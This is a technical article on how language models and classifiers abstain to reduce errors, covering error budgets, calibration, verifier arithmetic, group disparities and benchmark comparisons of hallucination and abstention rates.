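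The best gate's error rate has two parts. One is irreducible noise, the errors that would remain if the predictor always gave the most probable answer. The other is avoidable mistakes, where the predictor gives a less probable answer than it could have. A better predictor can remove the avoidable mistakes, but only more information about the case can remove the noise.

Ranking error can look like a floor because the error rate stops falling, even though a better score could lower it. Suppose the 6 errors in the high group all fall among 60 unit-conversion requests. The existing score doesn't distinguish among the group's 600 requests, so a stricter threshold can't bring the error rate below 1%. A gate that recognized unit conversions could withhold those 60 and release the other 540 with no errors.

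Missing information produces the opposite situation. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gave five language models factual questions, then the same questions without the thing they referred to. The models asked for clarification on 34% of the incomplete questions, but the error rate among the answers they gave rose from 39% to 52%. A better gate would have withheld answers to more of these questions. A more capable model could at best guess the missing detail, so the useful fallback is to ask the user for it.

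Rabanser and Papernot set out a fuller error budget, in which the selective classification gap is at most the sum of five terms.

| Term | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | Errors that the best predictor would still make on the released cases | More informative inputs; repeated labels to measure it |
| Approximation error | How far the model falls short of the best predictor on those cases | A larger or better-trained model |
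| Ranking error | Accuracy lost because the gate releases the wrong cases | Ensembles; a separate predictor of correctness |
| Statistical error | Chance variation in a finite test | More test cases |
| Remaining slack | Imperfect training, and inputs unlike those in training | Better optimization; adapting to the new inputs |

The printed formula for approximation error needs correcting. For a task with labels 0 and 1, the formula takes the absolute difference between the chance that the model's answer is right and the chance that the label is 1. If the label is certain to be 0 and the model says 0, the difference is 1, the largest possible value, even though the model is right.

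In other cases the term is too small for the bound to hold. Suppose every input has a 40% chance of having label 1, and the model always predicts 1. Its accuracy is 40% at full coverage and still 40% at 40% coverage, where perfect ordering would give 100%, so the gap is 60 points. The printed terms add up to only 40 points, all from noise. The appendix proof uses the same definition, so it has the same problem. Replacing the term with the best predictor's chance of being right minus the model's chance adds 20 points here, which brings the total to 60, and the bound holds.

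With this correction, noise and approximation error on the released cases already add up to the accepted error rate. The budget therefore sets an upper limit on the gap but doesn't break it down into parts. For a breakdown, it is safer to use the exact split into noise, avoidable mistakes and ranking error, with the first two measured on the cases the best gate would release.

The paper's experiments don't depend on the faulty term, because they measure the gap itself. The simplest use "two moons", an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. When Rabanser and Papernot made the crescents overlap more, accuracy fell at every coverage. When they replaced a model that can draw only a straight boundary with a small neural network, the curve of accuracy against coverage moved closer to perfect ordering. Larger networks also had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs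 in 100 categories. On versions of the CIFAR photographs relabelled by several people, the gap was wider for the images the labellers disagreed on most. It also widened when the researchers corrupted the images, and on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test slides come from a different hospital than its training slides.

A smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 language models gave similar results. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 59.6% to 74.5%, and reduced the average gap from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, the average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. This comparison is weak evidence about noise, because the researchers sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, and models may also disagree with people on questions that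 are hard but not noisy.

### Why rescaling the score changes nothing

Many confidence scores are too high or too low on average. Calibration adjusts them so that, for example, outputs with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If the adjustment keeps every case in the same order, it doesn't improve abstention at a given coverage, because a gate set to 80% coverage releases the same cases as before, with the same errors. Calibration still matters under Chow's rule, which sets its threshold as a probability.

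The most common calibration method, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw class scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. This preserves the ranking of cases by confidence when there are two classes, but can change it when there are three or more. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has a clear top class and two equally likely alternatives, while another has a top class with one close alternative and one distant one. Their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 before the scores are divided by three, and 0.411 and 0.428 after, so the second input moves ahead. On CIFAR-100, such swaps made little difference. Temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, whereas averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. Histogram binning, which replaces nearby scores with a single value, can make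 a gate worse because cases that previously had different scores become tied, and the ties have to be broken at random.

Replacing a poor score can make a large difference. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and the other came from asking the same model to check that answer. At a 10% error rate, coverage was 0.9% with the first score and 46.3% with the second. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, self-checking helped only modestly and did worse than a third score, the summed log-probability. Evidently, scores have to be tested on each task to find the best one.

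One way to look for ranking error is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the confidence score omits useful information. Rabanser and Papernot tried this with a small network that took the image classifier's internal features as input. Its predictions were little better than the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, but a good deal better on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 kinds of car. For the averaged networks, the improvement was small on all three datasets. A negative result is less informative than a positive one, because a different predictor might have detected a pattern that this one missed.

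### Confident mistakes set a floor

The accepted error rate in the example never falls below 1%, because 1% of the outputs with the highest score are wrong and no threshold can separate them from the correct ones with the same score.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a floor arises with semantic entropy, a popular score for language models. To compute it, a program samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If the answers disagree, the model is probably guessing. But a model that gives the same answer every time gets an entropy of zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. When Phillips and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on trivia questions, many right and wrong answers had zero entropy, so no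 threshold could separate them.

On biomedical questions, abstaining based on entropy scores could not bring Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15% without leaving nearly all the questions unanswered. When the researchers chose a threshold on one sample of questions to meet a strict target error rate, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that target.

Adding a second signal lowered the minimum error rate the gate could reach. Phillips and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a correctness probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer would be right. Among answers with an entropy of zero, probe scores varied, and the wrong answers often scored as riskier. On the trivia questions, entropy ranked Llama 3.2 3B's answers better than the probe did, but the probe was better for Qwen3 4B. Combining the two signals usually worked better than using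 either alone, but adding the probe to semantic entropy brought no reliable gain on the hardest medical questions. The tests covered only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and training the probe requires answers already marked right or wrong.

Models also make confident mistakes about facts they have learned. *HACK* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong despite having learned the right answer, and found that 9% to 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had reported about 20% for a Mistral model in one setting, and found such errors in larger models too. These figures are the share of errors that are confident, but the floor depends on the share of confident outputs that are wrong. In the 1,000-request example, the high group has 600 requests and 6 of the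 96 errors, so the floor is 1%. If 30% of the errors were in that group and its size stayed the same, the floor would be almost 5%.

In the worst case, a stricter confidence threshold makes a system less reliable, because mistakes are most common among its most confident answers. According to *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% with no gate to 11.3% on the tenth of questions where it was most confident.

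### Releasing only what cannot be wrong

Under strong assumptions, a gate can remove all errors and still let the system answer most requests. Suppose a pump fails above some fixed temperature that nobody knows. In tests it ran at 40 degrees and failed at 60. Every cut-off between the two fits the data and implies that the pump runs at 30 degrees and fails at 70, so the system can give those two answers with no risk of error. At 50 degrees, some of these cut-offs imply that the pump runs and others that it fails, so the system abstains.

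El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied this strategy in general. The system keeps every candidate rule that fits its training examples and answers only where all of those rules agree. It never errs if the labels contain no noise and the true rule is among the candidates. They proved that no other strategy with this guarantee can answer a larger share of cases. When the list of candidate rules is finite, the share left unanswered shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

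With infinitely many candidate rules, coverage is no longer guaranteed in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which the rules are flat boundaries between two classes and any system that must never err has to withhold every answer. For easier data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, they again guaranteed coverage that grows with the number of examples.

A system that is never allowed to err may have to abstain many times, even when the list of candidate rules is finite. Balsubramani gives the example of a hidden string of n binary digits, where the right answer is "yes" for that string and "no" for all others. A system that says no until it is corrected makes only one mistake, but one that may never err can be forced to abstain up to 2ⁿ − 1 times, or about a million times for 20 digits. With N candidate rules and k permitted mistakes, Balsubramani reports a method that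 abstains at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) times. For a million rules, that is 2,000 abstentions with one permitted mistake and 300 with two.

Most practical tasks don't meet the assumptions, since their labels contain noise and nobody can show that the true rule is among the candidates. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) dropped both requirements and showed that, under a milder condition on the task, a system that abstains on a shrinking share of cases can perform as well as the best candidate rule. Abstention then removes the extra errors that come from not knowing which rule is best, but only a better set of rules could remove the errors that the best rule itself makes.

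### When a good gate is as hard to build as a better model

On some tasks, a good enough gate would make abstention unnecessary. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer that the input fully settles, and a perfect gate withholds the 96 wrong answers out of 1,000. Reversing those 96 answers would make all 1,000 right, so anyone who could build this gate could also build a system with 100% accuracy.

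The argument extends to imperfect gates. If more than half of the yes-or-no answers a gate withholds are wrong, reversing all of them raises accuracy. Once the predictor already makes full use of all the information the gate uses, the gate withholds at least one right answer for every wrong one. When a question has more than two possible answers, ruling one out doesn't identify the right one, but the system can try the others until the gate accepts one. A four-option question takes at most four attempts.

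A similar argument applies to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves that a reliable detector of such inputs can be turned into a reliable classifier. Suppose a system accepts every unaltered input and never mislabels an input altered by up to some distance, though it may reject altered inputs. Given an input altered by up to half that distance, a program can search all the points within the same half-distance for one that the system accepts. The search succeeds because the original is among those points, and the system gives any accepted point the original's correct label because the point lies within the full distance of the original. The search would be far too slow to use, so the result limits what a detector can achieve but doesn't show how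 to build a practical classifier.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) examines an idealized detector that sees only examples of correct statements. Deciding whether another system ever produces anything incorrect is as hard as working out the complete set of correct statements from those examples, which is impossible for many collections of possible sets. If the detector also receives examples labelled as incorrect, detection always becomes possible eventually, though the theorem sets no limit on how many examples this takes. The result suggests why signals trained on labelled mistakes, like the probe used by Phillips and colleagues, can succeed where a model's own certainty fails.

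The difficulty of spotting errors also limits systems that correct their outputs instead of withholding them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested a system that flags doubtful claims and regenerates them using the correct reference value. Regeneration fixed 80% to 97% of the wrong claims that the system flagged. But the system flagged only 19% of wrong claims in one setting and 94% in another, and this difference accounted for most of the variation in the results. If 90% of repairs succeeded and no correct claims were spoiled, a starting error rate of 9.6% would fall to 8.0% in the first setting and 1.5% in the second.

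### When checking is easier than producing

The argument is much weaker where a wrong answer is easy to recognize but a right one is hard to find. Mathematical proof is the clearest case, because a proof may take years to discover but a program such as Lean can check each step mechanically. If the checker accepts only valid proofs and the formal statement matches what its users meant, the error rate among accepted proofs is zero, however poor the model is. The model's accuracy then limits only how often it delivers a proof. A model with a 10% chance of proving a given theorem on each attempt has about a 90% chance of proving it within 22 independent attempts. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of proving the theorem.

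Most checkers are less reliable. Suppose one passes a share t of right outputs and a share f of wrong ones. Right outputs that pass make up a × t of all requests, and wrong ones (1 − a) × f, so

accepted error rate = (1 − a)f / (at + (1 − a)f).

The next table shows the result for a checker that passes 95% of right outputs and 1% of wrong ones.

| Full accuracy | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|
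| 90% | 85.6% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 51% |

The same checker gives an error rate of about one in 860 with the strongest model and one in two with the weakest, because the weak model sends it many more wrong outputs. The checker multiplies the ratio of wrong to right outputs by f/t, here 1/95. A more capable model can therefore reach a given error rate with a much less strict checker. For a 0.1% error rate with 95% of right outputs still passing, the checker can pass about one in 117 wrong outputs if the model is 90% accurate, but only about one in 9,500 if it is 10% accurate.

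The formula treats t and f as fixed, but weaker models may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan tested this on two programming benchmarks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used each benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests as the standard of correctness. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. One such program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also dropped the digits after each decimal point. The ordinary tests missed the fault because they contained only whole numbers.

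This limits what repeated attempts can achieve. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's programs that pass the tests, the weak model cannot catch up, however much computing it uses. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models cannot catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

Repeated attempts can also raise the accepted error rate. Suppose half of a model's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it has a 90% chance of solving each easy task and a 1% chance of solving each hard one. It uses the checker from the table. With one attempt per task, coverage is 44% and 1.2% of accepted answers are wrong. If the model keeps trying until an answer passes the checker, every task ends in an accepted answer. The error rate is still 0.12% on the easy tasks, but it is 51% on the hard ones and about 26% overall. The error rate was low with one attempt per task because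 the system abstained on nearly all the hard tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models examined, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and people wrote the tests, so the exact numbers won't carry over to current systems. The ceiling still applies to any checker that sometimes passes wrong outputs, because it follows from the arithmetic.

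### Groups for whom abstention makes things worse

A gate can lower the overall error rate while raising it for some of the people it serves. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested standard classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In chest X-rays, for instance, patients with fluid around the lung often already have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

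Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell for the group the model handled worst. The more confident the model was about someone in this group, the more likely it was to be wrong. Results for the worst group were mixed on three other datasets. The fifth dataset tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another. As overall coverage fell to half, accuracy there rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst.

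Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when its answer is right and negative when it is wrong. A gate withholds the cases whose margins are closest to zero. When the margins form a symmetric bell curve and full accuracy is above 50%, the curve's centre is above zero, so the gate removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and accuracy rises. Below 50%, the reverse happens and accuracy falls. For example, withholding every case whose margin is within one standard deviation of zero raises a group's accuracy from 90% to about 98%, but lowers another's from 40% to about 32%. Jones and colleagues proved that the dividing line is 50% for a wide family of symmetric curves. Several of the real distributions were lopsided, which may explain some of the mixed results.

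The gap in error rates between groups can remain even when each group has the same coverage. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compared languages on a similar sentence task. When half of the cases in each language were released, 8% of the released answers were wrong in English and up to 29% in Urdu. Applying one threshold to every group can also make coverage unequal. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) shows that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership.

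A separate threshold for each group helps only where the score ranks that group's cases in roughly the right order, which it did not do for the worst group on CelebA. Changing the predictor did help. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimize the loss on whichever group was doing worst, which brought the groups' accuracies closer together when the models answered every case. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. This training method needs group labels, which are often unavailable.

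### Deciding whether to improve the gate or the model

These results suggest an order in which to look for the cause of a missed target. The cheapest checks come first.

1. **Compare the target with the perfect-ordering limit.** If the required coverage is above a/(1 − r), the predictor has to improve. Repeat the calculation for each group that the limit is meant to protect, using that group's own accuracy.
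2. **Plot the accepted error rate against coverage, again for each group.** A curve that levels off above the target points to confident mistakes or noise. A curve that rises as the gate gets stricter means that the score ranks some cases backwards.
3. **Try to predict the mistakes.** Train a second model on marked outputs, average several models, or add an outside checker. If any of these lowers the error rate at the same coverage, without changing the answers, the gate was at fault.
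4. **Look for missing information.** Give the same inputs to several experts who work independently. If careful experts disagree, the input may not settle the answer, and the system should ask for more. The test is only approximate, because experts can also share a mistake.
5. **Give the remaining confident mistakes to a stronger model.** If it answers them correctly from the same input, they were avoidable, and a more capable predictor would remove them.

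Suppose the example system has to answer 80% of requests with an accepted error rate of 1%. The perfect-ordering limit is 91.3% coverage, so the first check doesn't rule this out. At 80% coverage, the gate lets through an expected 26 errors, 20 of them in the medium group, but the target allows only 8. If a second model can tell which medium-confidence answers are likely to be wrong, a new gate may be enough. If it can't, but experts agree on the right answers, the team probably needs a better predictor. If it can't and the experts disagree, a better predictor may not help, and the team has to collect more information about each case or accept lower coverage.

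## What tests of language models show

The same language model usually produces the answers and determines which questions to decline. Predictor and gate are therefore one network, and a test measures only their joint result. Most benchmarks count a declined question as wrong, so the "accuracy" they report is 1 minus the non-delivery rate. This equals full accuracy only for a model that answers every question. To learn whether a new model makes fewer errors because it declines more questions or because it gets more right, a tester needs the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined. Ideally, the tester would also do a second run in which the model has to answer every question.

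### Why models make up facts

The tendency to make up facts begins in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved that this tendency would arise even if the text contained no errors. Their proof compares producing a valid response with judging whether a response is valid. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

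Imagine a quiz made up of responses that a model might give. Half are valid responses drawn from the training text, where "I don't know" counts as valid, and half are errors drawn at random from all the plausible ones. A language model can take this quiz without further training. It marks a response as valid if its own probability of producing that response is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The theorem is that

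rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of quiz mistakes − V/E − δ.

Here V is the number of valid responses, which is usually tiny compared with E. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses it marks as valid and the total that the training text gives to the same responses.

Considering the two kinds of quiz mistake separately explains the factor of two. If the model marks an error as valid, it produces that error with a probability above 1/E, but the error makes up only 1/(2E) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to the generated errors as to the quiz mistakes. If the model marks valid responses as errors, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/E, or V/E altogether, though the training text may give them far more. When δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability on low-probability responses as the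 training text does, so whatever the valid ones don't receive goes to errors.

Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It concerns how the model spreads its total probability, not whether its confidence in a particular answer is accurate.

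How badly a model does on the quiz depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, s, which is the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers. The idea goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing: the share of a sample that consists of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. A model that states birthdays as often as its training text does will have to invent about that share of them. With N training examples, the bound is

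error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. If 20% of a billion examples are singletons, each question has 364 possible wrong dates and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 18.9%. With only a million examples the same formula gives 7.7%, because the correction for chance is much larger. The bound is nearly tight for a billion examples, since a program that memorizes every answer it has seen, and guesses the others at the right frequency, errs just under 20% of the time.

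The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on the observation that a model can't do better than chance on a question whose answer isn't in its training text. This is because, after training, someone could choose at random which answer is right without changing the model.

A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. If it answers "I don't know" to every question, it never errs, but its δ is large because the training text seldom gives that answer. The theorem therefore sets a lower bound on the wrong-output rate of a pretrained model with no gate. A gate can remove these errors, but neither a gate nor a larger model trained on the same text can supply the missing birthdays. To lower the non-delivery rate on such questions, the system needs a source where it can look up the birthday.

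Other made-up answers have a different cause. Models miscount the letters in a word because they process text in chunks longer than a letter. They also invent references to books and articles, even though authors, publishers and other scholars mention most publications many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. In both cases the training text contains enough information to determine the answer, so a better model could give it.

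### Two small models with nearly the same knowledge

Developers can train a model to decline to answer after pretraining, but they have little reason to if they choose models by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave even slight credit for admitting uncertainty. On the other nine, a model that is unsure of an answer can earn points only by guessing.

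They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with answers that are easy to mark. They ran each model twice, first with the plain question and then with an instruction to make its best guess if unsure. The accepted error rates in the last column can be calculated from the other three columns.

| Model and wording | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accepted error rate |
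|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini would rank first on a leaderboard based on accuracy, though it gives almost four times as many wrong answers as the other model. In the second run, the two models have nearly the same full accuracy, about 20% and 22%, so nearly all of the difference in wrong answers is due to abstention.

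The two runs also indicate how well GPT-5-mini chooses which questions to decline. When it had to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, and the share of all questions it got right rose by 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the answers it had withheld would have been right, compared with 43% of those it gave. Choosing at random which 37% of the questions to answer would have left 78% of the answers wrong, and choosing perfectly would have left 41% wrong. The actual figure was 57%, so the model's choices were somewhat more than halfway from random to perfect.

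Even if it ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, this model wouldn't be a good source of answers to such questions. It gets 21.8% right when it answers all of them, so it can answer at most 24% if no more than one answer in ten may be wrong. No gate can bring its non-delivery rate below 78%.

### Withholding answers that change on a second try

Kalai and colleagues then added a gate to four stronger models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For each SimpleQA question, the model produced two answers independently and then judged whether they agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise it replied "I don't know".

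The article gives average scores under two marking schemes. With no penalty for errors, the score is the share of right answers. With a penalty of 1, it is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the second score from the first gives the wrong-output rate. Gemini 3 Pro without the check scores 0.71 and 0.43, so it answered 28% of all questions wrongly. The table gives this rate for all four models, before and after the check. Because the published scores are rounded, the rates may be off by a percentage point or two.

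| Model | Right | Wrong-output rate | Accepted error rate | Non-delivery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 28% → 13% | 29% → 39% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 47% → 25% | 51% → 58% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 29% | 51% → 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 45% → 37% | 63% → 66% |

In every row, the wrong-output rate and the accepted error rate fall while the non-delivery rate rises. The tradeoff varies by model. GPT-5 lost 7 right answers for every 30 wrong ones it avoided, and Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 for every 19. If an abstention scores zero, the check therefore raises GPT-5's score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a right one, and Gemini 3 Pro's when it is more than about half. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty for wrong answers, so the check lowered all four models'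 scores.

The errors that remain are mostly ones that the model gave twice. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 remained after the check, compared with two-thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined a third of the questions before the check, probably including many on which its answers would have varied. A second try helps less when the model has already declined the questions it would have answered inconsistently.

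A better gate could still have reduced errors with the same models. When Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that only right answers would count, it answered 71% of the questions correctly. A gate that ranked every right answer above every wrong one could have released answers to 70% of the questions, the coverage the model reached with the check, with no errors. In fact, 13% of the released answers were wrong. GPT-5's full accuracy was about 50%, so at its coverage of 56%, even perfect ranking would leave 11% of the released answers wrong. The actual figure was 25%, so more than half of its errors came from how the gate ranked the answers. It is unknown how much of this improvement a real gate could achieve.

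The experiment also compares two ways to use the extra computing needed for a second answer and a judge. In the runs that did not penalize guessing, the judge picked the better answer when the two differed, which raised the share of right answers by only one or two percentage points. When the second answer and the judge were used for abstention, the share of wrong answers fell by 10 to 32 points. So with this amount of extra computing, abstention reduced wrong answers far more than improving the predictor did. People who need every question answered benefit only from the small gain in right answers.

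All four models date from 2025, and the researchers ran them on default settings without trying to equalize costs. The differences between rows are therefore weak evidence about which developer's model abstains best.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

A plain question doesn't indicate how bad a wrong answer would be. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which add the marking scheme to the question. One version gives partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, then by Chow's rule the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. In general, a reward of t for abstaining leads to the same choices as a penalty of L = t/(1 − t) for an error, so rewards of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

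With one exception, the models declined more questions at each higher threshold. At a penalty of 1, stating the scoring scheme raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding a consistency check raised the scores further, to 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.26 for Grok 4.

At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models without the check had negative scores, although the question stated the price of an error. A program that always abstains scores zero, so it would have beaten them. The reason is clear if the score is written as

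coverage × (1 − (1 + L) × accepted error rate),

which is negative whenever the accepted error rate is above 1/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the break-even point is 25%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 10%. The models had instructions to answer only when they were more than 75% or 90% likely to be right, and more than a quarter or a tenth of their answers were wrong.

This result is evidence against letting a model apply the threshold by itself. A developer who has marked answers may still find a cut-off that gives a 10% error rate, because the model could still rank its answers well. The consistency check alone isn't enough at the highest penalty. On plain questions, the figures for Gemini 3 Pro with the check give a score of 0.61 − 3 × 0.09 = 0.34 at a penalty of 3, but −0.20 at a penalty of 9, because 13% of its released answers are still wrong.

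Kalai and colleagues point out that real users seldom state a confidence threshold, so tests with plain questions are closer to everyday use. Open rubrics suit a developer who knows how harmful an error would be in a particular application and can say so in the instructions.

### What a hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has tested newer models separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company issued version 1.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which leaves out questions that were public or had become too easy and adds new ones. This version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and the models answer them without tools such as web search.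 Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

The test's best-known figure is the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, whether it answered wrongly, answered in part or declined. In other words,

hallucination rate = wrong-output rate / non-delivery rate.

A hallucination rate of 50% therefore means that, of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it gets half wrong and leaves the rest unanswered or incomplete. It does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. A system that never declines has a rate of 100% even if it makes only one mistake in a thousand.

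The rate can also rise when the model gives no more wrong answers than before. Suppose a model gets 50% of the questions right and 10% wrong, and declines 40%. Its hallucination rate is 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. A new version correctly answers half of the questions that the old one declined, so it gets 70% right and the same 10% wrong, and declines 20%. Its hallucination rate is 10/(10 + 20), or 33%.

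For a gate, the wrong-output rate and the accepted error rate are more informative, and both can be calculated from the published figures. The wrong-output rate is the hallucination rate times the share of questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%, so wrong answers make up 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions. If only the accuracy or only the hallucination rate is available, the other can be calculated from the net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The numbers below are approximate and are for version 1.1, with partial answers counted as abstentions.

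| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong-output rate | Accepted error rate | Non-delivery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 52% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% | 32% |

The models' ranking by non-delivery is the exact reverse of their ranking by wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 suits users who need as many right answers as possible and can spot the false ones. Those who will rely on every answer would be better served by Gemini 4 Argon, which is wrong in about one answer in 24 but leaves half of the questions without a right answer. Newer models have since moved ahead on accuracy, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

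Two successive Gemini models show why the second run, in which the model must answer every question, matters. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on the original 6,000 questions barely changed, while the hallucination rate fell sharply. The newer model's accuracy was 55%, so each 10-point drop in its hallucination rate eliminated wrong answers on 4.5% of the questions. A gate that blocked wrong answers and few correct ones would produce the same pattern.

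Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's accuracy on the same questions was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and that its hallucination rate was only 15%. Argon may have withheld some right answers it could have given. On version 1.1 of the test, the later model Carbon answered about 63% of the questions, compared with 50% for Argon, and roughly four in five of the extra answers were right. Google may have taught Carbon more facts, or it may have made Carbon abstain less often with much the same knowledge. The published figures fit either explanation. Requiring both models to answer every question would distinguish between them.

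A single overall score also hides the tradeoff between getting more answers right and getting fewer wrong. On the original questions, Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost the same net score, 42 and 43. Argon was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on about 7.5%, while GPT-6 Astra was right on 63% and wrong on about 19%. The net score subtracts one right answer for each wrong one. If each wrong answer cancelled three right ones, Argon would score about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6. With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra would lead by 13 points.

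In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed 1% as the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions. The model was MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters and is very small by current standards. A rate of 1% means that the model answered at most 1% of the questions wrongly, but a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A low rate also doesn't show that the answers a model gives are reliable. If a model with a 1% rate got 5% of the questions right, about 16% of its answers would be wrong, and if it got 1% right, about half would be.

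### Whether larger models abstain better

OpenAI argued in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that small models may recognize their limits more easily. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. MiniCPM5-1B's result is at least consistent with this argument.

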